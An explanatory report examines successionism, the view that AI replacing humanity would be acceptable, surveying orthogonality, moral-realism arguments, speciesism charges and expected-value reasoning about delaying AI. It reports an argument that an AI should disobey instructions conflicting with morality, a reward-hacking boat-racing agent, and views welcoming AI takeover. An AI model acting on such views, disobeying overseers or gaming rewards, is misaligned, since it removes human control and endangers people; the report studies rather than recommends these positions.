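# Successionism as a fallback when AI's benevolence toward humans is doubted

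## What successionism claims and what would count as a fallback

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, even if humans died out. It comes up in arguments about how fast companies should build AI. People who want AI soon have to address the possibility that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks, would not be kind. Some of them reply that it will treat humans well because it is intelligent, which this report calls the benevolence claim. When an opponent challenges that claim, the person who made it can defend it, withdraw it, or say that human survival was never so important.

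A speaker who takes the last course is using successionism as a fallback, a position that someone adopts or first states only after an opponent has challenged one of their earlier claims. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because people who accept human replacement differ a good deal in what they accept and on what terms, and it is often unclear when they began to accept it.

Many of the accelerationists in these disputes belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants developers to advance AI and other technology as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Beff Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, whose *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* ground the movement in thermodynamics. They argue that life arose as matter rearranged itself to capture energy, and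 that e/acc aims to speed that process up. A person can want AI quickly for medicine or economic growth without being a successionist.

### Four answers to the question

The first possible answer is that the superintelligence will be kind. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) describes a common argument for this in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually, so a more advanced mind should be gentler still.

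The orthogonality thesis challenges this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at these while its only aim was to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis concerns what is possible. It implies that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but it does not show that any particular superintelligence would be unkind.

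Someone who doubts AI's benevolence may still argue that humans can control it. Yampolskiy records several versions of this argument, including that we can switch AI off, reprogram it, or build it as a tool with no aims of its own. He replies to the first that computer viruses are malevolent AIs of very low capability, and they have not been simple to switch off. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, made the tool argument at a symposium in New York in September 2025, and most of his audience disagreed.

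They had come to discuss a different answer, conditional successionism, which accepts replacement only by an AI that meets stated tests, such as being conscious. The organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, calls such an AI a worthy successor. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes his definition, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly see it, and not humanity, govern and decide the future of life. Some people who are not accelerationists also hold this position. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, as saying he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed their existence. These conditions are demanding, so Yudkowsky can hold this view and still oppose every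 AI project now under way.

The remaining answer is that replacement is acceptable whatever the AI is like. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because developers had trained the AIs on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Being trained on human text could count as a condition, but every current language model meets it, including one that would treat people monstrously.

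The two forms of acceptance are value judgements, whereas kindness and control are predictions that could in principle be shown to be false. A person can make those judgements while agreeing with every frightening prediction about AI. This separates acceptance from "Let's Gamble", another answer on Yampolskiy's list, which is the view that we may get lucky because only a small share of possible AIs are malicious. Someone who takes that view still counts human extinction as a loss.

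### Neighbouring views

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave successionism its name in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He used the term to mean foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepting that. Critch foresees this outcome but does not accept it. He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at around 15 percent, and he started a healthcare company partly to help keep the economy serving humans. Predicting that AI will take over therefore does not make someone a successionist, and some of the most pessimistic forecasters are among the strongest opponents of successionism.

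Calling succession inevitable comes closer to successionism, but it is only a forecast unless the speaker adds that people should welcome it or not resist it. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a sensible distinction here. Its author could understand someone who thought the end unavoidable and took comfort in the AIs that would carry on, but objects to the demand that people be happy about human extinction and choose it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, calls succession inevitable and adds that we should not resist it, which makes his statement successionist.

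Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* describes transhumanism as the belief that we should develop and use technologies of human enhancement, which might bring anything from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. An interview with the investor Peter Thiel shows how easily this view can be confused with successionism. When a *New York Times* interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for so long that the interviewer remarked on it. He then said yes, and explained that he wanted people to be able to transform their whole bodies and that he would rather keep a body than have a computer program simulate him. Torres, who retells the exchange, counts this as a wish to supplant our species. That reading is too coarse for this report, because someone can hope to live for a thousand years in an altered body without thinking it would be fine to die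 and have a machine take his place.

Uploading, the copying of a mind onto a computer, blurs the boundary of what counts as replacement. Torres argues that an upload would not be the same person as the original, because two copies could run at once, one in France and one in China, and a single person cannot be in both places. If that is right, a plan for everyone to upload amounts to replacement, though its supporters would not describe it that way. Their description matters more here because the question is what they think they are accepting.

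Giving up power is different from accepting extinction. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humans could lose much of that ability and go on living, perhaps comfortably. So a person who would let an AI run the government may not accept human extinction, and finding out requires a separate question.

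### Wanting replacement and not minding it

Some successionists want humans to go extinct. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues that resources are finite and that artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than ours, so we should "engineer our extinction" to make room. Others hold only that it does not matter whether humans survive. Torres calls this view extinction neutralism in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* and gives the example of the transhumanist Ben Goertzel, who suggests that "legacy humans" might persist alongside their successors.

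Torres thinks the difference disappears in practice, since successors with better uses for our resources would have good reason to get rid of us. That may be true of the outcome, but it is a poor guide to what a given person believes. An inference about someone's view can't replace their own statement of it, as Torres's treatment of the philosopher Toby Ord shows. Ord has written that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity. Torres places him somewhere between neutralism and wanting extinction, while conceding that Ord never says our species should then die out.

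Indifference need not come from a theory about AI. Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to successionism. Some involve admiring AI, such as falling in love with one or thinking of AIs as humanity's children. Others are ordinary, such as caring more about one's own goals than about everyone else, or pursuing a short-term aim and ignoring the consequences. Someone with these ordinary attitudes may never have had a view on whether a superintelligence would be kind, in which case their indifference is not a fallback from believing that it would be.

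Successionists who argue their case often accuse their opponents of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The term comes from debates about animals. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes how using it against defenders of humanity casts their position as bigotry against digital minds. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made the charge against Elon Musk in 2015. Someone who has welcomed AI successors for decades can make this accusation, and so can someone who only recently gave up on AI being kind, so it isn't possible to tell them apart by the accusation alone.

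### A test for a shift

To show that a person moved from the benevolence claim to successionism, the evidence has to contain three things, in this order:

1. a statement by that person that AI will treat humans well;
2. a challenge to that statement;
3. a later statement by the same person that human survival does not matter.

An optimist who says that "humanity" will flourish may be using the word to include posthuman descendants. Such a person can sincerely promise that humanity will survive while expecting *Homo sapiens* to disappear. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If the optimist later says that biological humans are dispensable, they haven't changed their view, although the listener now understands it better.

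To count as a fallback, the successionist claim must respond to a doubt about whether AI would be kind to humans. Suppose someone says that engineers will keep AI under control, hears that they may fail, and answers that it would not matter. That person has retreated to successionism, but from a claim about control rather than kindness. The final statement must also be about the worth of human survival. "Nobody can stop it" and "the benefits justify the risk" don't qualify, because the first is a forecast and the second is a bet.

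Two other patterns can look like a shift. In the first, a person has accepted human replacement from the start. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a philosophical article about AI and human extinction, traces the idea that our replacement could be desirable to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994, long before e/acc existed. In the second, a person believes both that a superintelligence will almost certainly be kind and that it would be no tragedy if it replaced us. Such a person is likely to start with the reassuring claim and state the other when pressed. In a transcript this would look like a change of mind, and only an earlier record of the speaker's views could show that it wasn't.

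That record is often missing, partly because successionists know how their view sounds to others. Vox's reporter could attend the New York symposium only by agreeing to name nobody except the keynote speakers. Silence about succession before a debate is therefore weak evidence that the speaker did not already accept it. For this reason, a fallback includes a position that someone first states under challenge. The test can detect a change in what people say, but it will seldom settle what they privately believed. The AI company researcher who spoke over drinks after the symposium supplies only the third item, so his remark is not evidence for or against a shift.

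Kulveit gives a reason to expect some shifts. People who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think well of themselves. Believing that replacement is good, or heroic, relieves the strain. They can also relieve it by deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to get there first, and Kulveit regards successionism as one of the less common outcomes. His essay is about why ideas spread through a population, and he deliberately says little about individuals. He also describes a retreat within successionism. Its defenders argue that the kinds of succession now likely would be good, but when challenged they claim only that some kind of succession might someday be good. A critic who expects people to abandon the benevolence claim could easily mistake this retreat for an example of that.

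Successionism may not always be a retreat, however. Yampolskiy sorted objections to AI risk into six groups, and the ethical group lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" and "Let the Smarter Beings Win" as separate entries. He says people who make the second objection don't deny that superintelligence puts humanity in great danger, but think replacement by more advanced sentient beings would be good overall. He names the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that humanity should make room for such beings. That argument doesn't depend on having once hoped that machines would be kind. But Yampolskiy was classifying arguments, not tracking the people who make them, so his list doesn't show how many people who now hold the second view used to expect superintelligence to be benevolent.

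## Does doubting AI's kindness lead logically to accepting replacement?

Someone who stops expecting AI to be kind and then says that human survival doesn't matter may only be following an argument to its conclusion. This depends on why they expected kindness and which part of their reasoning a critic attacked.

The philosophical case for expecting kindness usually starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

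1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover them.
3. An agent that knows what is right will do it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will do what is right.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about values. But it also concludes from this premise that an AI whose instructions conflicted with true morality would have a duty to disobey them.

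The conclusion doesn't yet mention humans, so the benevolence claim also needs the premise that treating humans well is part of what is right. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) lists this premise separately in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He thinks his premises might all be true, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them.

### If morality turns out not to favour humans

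Suppose someone accepts all three premises and then becomes convinced that a superintelligence would end humanity. By their own reasoning, ending humanity must be right, because they believe the machine will know what is right and do it. They have dropped the assumption that morality favours humans, but they haven't retreated from the argument, because acceptance follows from the same premises that made them optimistic. If they had never said before that they accepted replacement, their statement would still pass the test for a fallback, even though they would have changed their mind only about what morality requires.

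Philosophers who disagree about AI risk accept this inference. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk fails. They add that if ending our species were the most ethical course, we should "probably not call this a risk". Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis against them, but writes that if our extinction were morally good, "we probably ought not to resist it".

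The morally right outcome could plausibly be bad for humans. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, retells a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, we ought to maximise pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence acting on this theory would turn all the matter it could into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die.

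Hendrycks also considers other moral theories. A Kantian AI, which treats every reasoning being as an end, could not kill us but would not have to care whether our lives went well. An AI might instead follow John Rawls and ask what society it would choose without knowing its own place in it. That could work out well for us, but the AI might not consider that it could be a human, just as people who try this rarely consider that they could be a cow.

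Doubting AI's kindness leads to acceptance in this way only if the critic doubts that morality favours humans. The orthogonality thesis implies instead that a superintelligence may not care about moral truths even if it discovers them. We then can't infer that whatever it does is right, so the argument for deferring to it fails along with the argument for expecting kindness. Anyone who concedes this and still says replacement would be fine needs a new reason.

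People whose optimism about AI never depended on moral truth also need a separate argument for accepting replacement. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways intelligence might lead to benevolence. An AI might find kindness useful, keep a kind disposition it already had, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each route insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. On the first route, Hendrycks observes that humans often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and far more capable AIs might find that we have as little to offer them. If an AI was kind only because kindness was useful to it, its decision to stop would give us no evidence about what is right.

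### How well the premises hold up

Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 percent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. The third premise is more contested because it relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. About 41 percent of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45 percent opposed it. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

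In one case, doubt about the first premise does lead directly to indifference. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the odds of moral realism at about 85 percent, and argues that if realism is false then nothing matters, so it isn't bad that everyone dies. But many people who reject realism think that plenty of things matter. Häggström is one of them, and he cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist but is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. If nothing did matter, the AI's achievements wouldn't matter either, and there would be no moral reason to build it.

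The dispute over the second premise is partly about the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for AI risk in two steps. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think the first step is about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it, while the second holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the steps, the argument is invalid.

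Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence in both steps. If both concern general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for moral reasons, and a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. A Go program becomes dangerous only once it can think beyond the board and see, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think this broadly would realise that killing humans improves its chances, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go.

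Häggström answers that the machine could consider the second thought and reject it as false. If winning is its only goal, then to it "better" means more wins, and greater intelligence helps it avoid false beliefs. The same holds when an AI reflects on the goal itself. An AI that maximises paperclips might wonder whether to preserve ecosystems instead, but it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers 100 quadrillion paperclips if it does.

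As Häggström admits, this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which would be false if intelligence did force minds to discover and obey moral truths. He has shown how a superintelligence could remain unmoved by morality, but he hasn't proved that one would. Müller and Cannon's argument, if it succeeds, removes one argument that superintelligence is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be good, let alone good to humans. They even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion, possibly without harming anyone.

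I find the third premise the weakest.

Smarter people may well reason better about morality. Dung's summary of his paper repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. But understanding morality is different from caring about it, and Dung points out that a superintelligence could write the world's best ethics papers while wanting only paperclips.

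Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it, which seems to rule out an AI that makes moral judgements but isn't moved by them. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about behaviour. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone.

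David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs that motivate action.

Existing AI gives some support to this separation of skill from goals. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it, and Dung notes that they can make it very good at earning almost any reward, however silly. Hendrycks describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that rewarded it for hitting targets. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored higher than agents that followed the course.

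A game-playing agent is much narrower than a superintelligence, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train very broad abilities with any reward they chose. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together with sensitivity to everything else, so that removing it would damage an AI's general intelligence. Railton's suggestion is a better basis for optimism than internalism because it concerns how minds learn, but it is still a hypothesis.

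*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that critics of AI also overreach when they show that bad goals are possible and then treat them as likely. That criticism is fair, and it means everyone, including people who would accept replacement, still has to estimate how likely bad goals are.

### From "moral" to "interesting"

Someone who can no longer claim that AI will be moral may argue instead that it will be more complex, more interesting or more intelligent than we are, and that this is what counts. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says that humans will not remain the crown of creation. Schmidhuber finds this acceptable because he sees us as a tiny part of a grander scheme that leads the universe toward higher complexity. The quotation doesn't show whether he ever believed AI would be benevolent, but anyone who has given up that belief could use the same reasoning.

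Whether an AI civilisation is interesting depends on what its members do, which depends on their goals. The orthogonality thesis therefore still seems to matter, even if we assume nothing about the AI's morals. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that calculates the digits of pi forever than one with human-like values. Such an AI might be able to compose wonderful music but never have a reason to.

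*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI studies physics because that helps it make paperclips, but it makes no art, has no interest in philosophy, and isn't conscious. The essay suggests that art and music may come mostly from our drive to signal to one another, in which case intelligence alone wouldn't produce them. People raise the same objection in live debates when they ask whether a superintelligence could have boring goals.

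Competition might make things worse. Hendrycks imagines AIs that can edit their own values. Those that cared about beauty or pleasure would lose ground to those that cared only about surviving and spreading, until only the latter were left. He presents this as a possibility, but it is a problem for anyone who trusts evolution to produce worthwhile successors.

Someone who accepts replacement because the AI would be more intelligent doesn't have to predict its goals, since a superintelligence is more intelligent than us by definition. But they do have to believe that intelligence is worth having whatever its purpose, and so accept being replaced by an AI that fills the galaxy with paperclips. That view is consistent. If they reject that outcome, they were assuming the AI would do something better with its intelligence, which is a prediction about its goals.

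### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) starts from confidence about what AI will be like. He assumes we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes we could fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty and arbitrary prejudice, which he regards as features of our species that other intelligent beings need not have.

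Shiller also relies on a moral principle. Most people agree that we shouldn't cause great hardship for future generations for a small gain to ourselves, for example by warming the climate. They think so even though our choices affect who is born, so the people who suffer would not have existed had we acted differently. Shiller can find no good way to separate this duty from a duty to benefit future generations greatly when it requires little sacrifice from us.

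From this he concludes that humanity should make way for artificial creatures once they could live much better lives on the same resources. He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation could be smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He says this would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't say that we would be obliged to do it.

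He answers three objections:

- Human imperfections may give our lives depth. Shiller replies that we could give artificial creatures whichever imperfections improve a life, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal set ourselves.
- We could improve humans instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't made for easy repair, and humans would still need more resources.
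- Humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans if the species had value in itself.

The last reply weakens the case for extinction. If there are enough resources to keep some humans, we don't have to choose between them and their successors. In the hedonium case, as Häggström recounts, Bostrom suggested converting almost the whole accessible universe but setting aside the Milky Way for us. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Shiller was writing about the resources of one planet, where keeping humans would take a larger share, but successors that could leave Earth would need our share much less.

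Some reasons for creating artificial beings don't require humans to disappear. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die.

Shiller accepts that sceptics may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could know we had. They could also hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that we owe little to future generations. He warns them against attachment to their own species, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. This is a version of the charge of speciesism.

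Someone who doubts that AI will be kind has a more direct reason to reject Shiller's argument. He opens by saying there is something selfish about fearing AIs that we can't predict or control, but then assumes that we will be able to give them good characters. Anyone who thinks we may fail at this can't use his argument. He also argues only for gradual, voluntary replacement by creatures we design, so his case doesn't support accepting an AI that kills us.

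### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows what a person who doubts AI's values would have to believe to accept replacement. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a good successor's future 10 and an empty future 0. If replacement has a chance *p* of producing a good successor and otherwise leaves an empty future, its expected value is 10*p*, which equals the value of the human future when *p* is 10 percent.

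So far the calculation has left out the deaths of everyone alive. If we subtract an amount *c* for the people killed, replacement is better only when 10*p* − *c* is greater than 1. The break-even chance rises to 15 percent if *c* is 0.5, and to 30 percent if *c* is 2. If *c* is 9, replacement only breaks even when good successors are certain.

The size of *c* depends on a moral judgment that arithmetic can't settle. Someone who adds up the welfare of all future lives may make *c* tiny, because the people alive now are a small share of everyone who might ever live. Someone who thinks that killing violates people's rights may refuse to include *c* in the sum at all. *Should The Future Be Human?* supports the appeal to rights with the example of an advanced, presumably conscious alien fleet coming to kill us and take Earth's resources. Its author bets that even Larry Page would side with the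 humans.

Doubt about AI's values affects *p* as well. If an AI has killed everyone, that is usually evidence that its values are bad, although a ruthless AI could in principle still be a good successor by building a marvellous civilisation. Suppose that AIs with good values make good successors, while AIs with bad values leave an empty future and would remove humans in 80 percent of cases. The table shows the chance that an AI which had removed us had good values, first if good AIs would do so in only 5 percent of cases, and then if they always would, as in the hedonium case.

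| Initial chance that the AI has good values | Chance of a good successor if good AIs rarely remove humans | Chance of a good successor if good AIs always remove humans |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 92% |
| 50% | 6% | 56% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 6% |

In both columns, more doubt about AI's values makes replacement a worse bet. If good AIs rarely remove humans, the chance of a good successor drops from well above the 10 percent threshold to below it as confidence in AI's values falls from 90 to 50 percent. For people who think a good AI would always remove us, the chance stays above the threshold at lower confidence, but it too has fallen below by 5 percent.

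A person can still come to accept replacement by valuing the outcomes differently. If good successors are worth 1,000 human futures, the break-even chance of getting them falls to 0.1 percent, provided the killing itself isn't counted as a harm. If human survival is worth nothing, no minimum chance is needed. Both are value judgements, and learning that AI might be unkind supports neither.

### Why even a successionist could wait

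Valuing successors very highly also makes it more important that they turn out well. If good successors are worth 1,000 human futures, each percentage point added to the chance of getting them is worth ten human futures. Hendrycks uses similar reasoning against people who welcome AI as the next stage of cosmic evolution. Taking their hopes at face value, he says that slowing AI down would at worst lose them a few colonised galaxies per year, whereas rushing could produce an undesirable future or destroy us, and so lose everything they hope for.

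Suppose that each year of delay loses five galaxies out of a hundred billion. Ten years would lose fifty, or one part in two billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of a good outcome by a larger proportion than that.

Haste may also harm the successors. Hendrycks argues that unrestrained competition could leave AIs in perpetual conflict with each other, and that they might suffer from it. Someone who cares about AIs for their own sake therefore has a reason to want less competition in AI development.

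Waiting also keeps the choice open, while people can't reconsider if humans die out first. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes holding AI's general capability to about the human level, and points out that people could still decide to go further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion.

Delay would be less attractive if developers wasted the time, if a more reckless developer used it to get ahead, or if another catastrophe struck first. Many people also want AI soon because it might cure diseases that are killing people now. That is a serious reason to hurry, but it depends on those people surviving to be cured, so someone who says human survival doesn't matter can't appeal to it.

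## Is preferring humans a prejudice, and what would a successor have to be?

Successionists often accuse people who value human survival of speciesism. Many people already accept that charge when it concerns animals, so it helps to know what the word meant there and how much of that meaning applies to machines.

### From pigs to machines

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's principle is equal consideration of interests, so equally bad pain counts equally whether a pig or a human feels it. This doesn't mean treating pigs and humans alike, since a pig has no interest in voting. One of his main arguments compares animals with humans of similar abilities. A newborn baby can't reason better than an adult pig, so someone who would allow a painful experiment on the pig but never on the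 baby can't be basing the distinction on reasoning ability. Singer thinks they are basing it on species, which he considers no better than basing it on race.

Equal consideration doesn't make all lives equally valuable. Singer also held that death is usually worse for a being that makes plans, because it loses what it was planning for. Anderson, writing on theories of species equality, finds a tension between these ideas of equal consideration and unequal value, which the philosopher Dale Jamieson described by adapting Orwell: animals are all equal, "but some are more equal than others". Singer can answer that beings that make plans have more at stake. That answer supports the successionist's case, because a machine might have more at stake than any human.

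A strong argument for successionism starts with the question of why humans matter more than pigs. *Humans First*, a psychological study of how people value animals, distinguishes two possible reasons people value humans more. They may value mental capacities that animals lack but other beings could have, such as complex language, planning and moral judgement, or they may value humans for being human. The first reason sounds more respectable, but anyone who gives it accepts a standard that machines could meet and perhaps exceed.

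*Superhuman Moral Standing* considers three versions of that standard. If pleasure and pain are what matter, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than we are might deserve much more weight in our decisions. If reasoning matters, as it did for Kant, beings who reason far better than we do might rank above us, much as many people think we rank above dogs. If human life is distinctively valuable because we can flourish, for example through close friendships, future AIs might do that better too. None of these standards depends on DNA, so an opponent who accepts one of them and still says that humans must always come first is appealing to species after all.

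Singer, however, asked people to stop ignoring interests that pigs already have, whereas most of the machines in this argument don't exist and so have no interests to ignore. People can also give full weight to the suffering of pigs without believing that humans should make way for them. Similarly, if a conscious AI existed, equal consideration would forbid torturing it for fun, but it wouldn't determine how many more we should build or require us to die to free up electricity for them.

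A successionist can't get from equal consideration to replacement without also assuming that creating a better-off being can make up for losing an existing one. In earlier editions of *Practical Ethics*, Singer rejected this assumption for beings that are aware of themselves over time. Such a being wants to go on living, and creating someone else, however happy, doesn't satisfy that desire. On this view, it would be very hard to justify killing humans to make room for happier machines, even though human DNA has no moral weight. People who would ignore an AI's suffering can fairly be called speciesist, but the charge is much weaker against people who only refuse to be replaced by AI.

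### Taking humanity's side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in "The Human Prejudice", a posthumous essay published in 2006. He denied that it resembles racism. Racists, he argued, seldom treat "he's white" as a sufficient reason. When pressed, they falsely claim that the other race is stupid or dishonest. But people can give "she's a human being" as their reason for rescuing a stranger without having to say what else is good about her. Williams also thought that favouring humans doesn't imply they are important to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important.

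Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will go better once they have removed us. Some humans might be persuaded, and Williams thought the right question to ask them was which side they were on.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. This is a good reply, since people have used loyalty to excuse a great deal of killing. But those cases mostly involve attacking outsiders, while the humans in Williams's example are resisting their own removal. A soldier who burns a village and a villager who defends it are both loyal to their own side, but we don't judge them alike. Williams's argument is less useful against a gradual replacement that people choose, because then nobody is attacking us and it isn't clear what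 taking humanity's side would mean.

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* bases its argument on rights instead of loyalty. Alexander thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Their right to life didn't depend on being better than the English. He applies the same reasoning to his alien fleet. Aliens who want to exterminate us would be violating our basic rights to life, liberty and property, and their willingness to do so would show that they were less superior than they believed.

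A successionist can reply that if AIs are persons, they have rights too, perhaps including a right not to be owned by a company. The successionist can add that rights against killing don't guarantee that humans stay in charge or that the species survives. AIs could come to control nearly everything through ordinary trade without violating anyone's property rights, and people could stop having children. Alexander can accept both points, because he says he would be most willing to give way to an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. Only someone who thinks a large enough benefit can justify killing has to reject his argument outright.

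### Preferring one's own descendants

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes, as Williams might not have, that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to let anyone do the same to humanity.

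She would accept humans changing very gradually, with each generation producing and approving of the next, as happened between our ape ancestors and us. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, then sterilise the chimps and take over. The takeover is peaceful, but it leaves the chimps with no descendants. She is even unsure whether she would object to editing herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, provided she could reflect on each step.

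Panickssery says biology built this preference into her, but a preference isn't justified just because it is instinctive. As one of her critics answered, biology also gave him a desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another reply is that people can love beings who aren't their biological kin, so a successor might inspire the affection we feel for grandchildren. In a separate discussion of successionism, a commenter felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs. The two seemed equally remote from the commenter's values.

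That comment shows that not everyone shares Panickssery's preference, but her argument doesn't depend on everyone sharing it. She says that people with different attachments have a common interest in being free to act on them, not that strangers should prefer her family to theirs. That makes partiality much easier to defend, because it comes with a limit. I may favour my children but not kill yours. The same limit would protect conscious AIs from us once they existed, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create them.

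### Does the case for delay depend on favouring humans?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has accused people who want to slow AI down of speciesism. He objects to an argument common among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. According to this argument, we should slow AI if doing so makes extinction even slightly less likely, because extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could contain, while delay would only postpone that value a little.

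Barnett thinks this works for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AIs that killed everyone might build one across many galaxies. Someone who wants to maximise well-being, no matter whose it is, should regret this only to the extent that the AIs' civilisation would be worth less than ours. He says that supporters of delay rarely argue that it would be. Many of them think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of, which suggests that AIs could be conscious. He concludes that their argument depends on an attachment to the human species.

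He thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but also that they have a lot to gain from AI soon. In an exchange with a critic, he supposed that pausing for ten years would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. Around 68 million people would die in each of those years. If AI medicine could have saved all of them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, about 8.3 percent of the world's population, to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

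On those assumptions, a ten-year pause helps people now alive only if it cuts the risk by more than 8.3 percentage points. The most generous of them is that, without a pause, AI would prevent every death from the first day. If it prevented a quarter of them, the threshold would fall to about 2 points. The critic agreed that a pause wouldn't be worthwhile if future people counted for nothing and it cut the risk by less than about a point per year, but he expected a notably larger cut.

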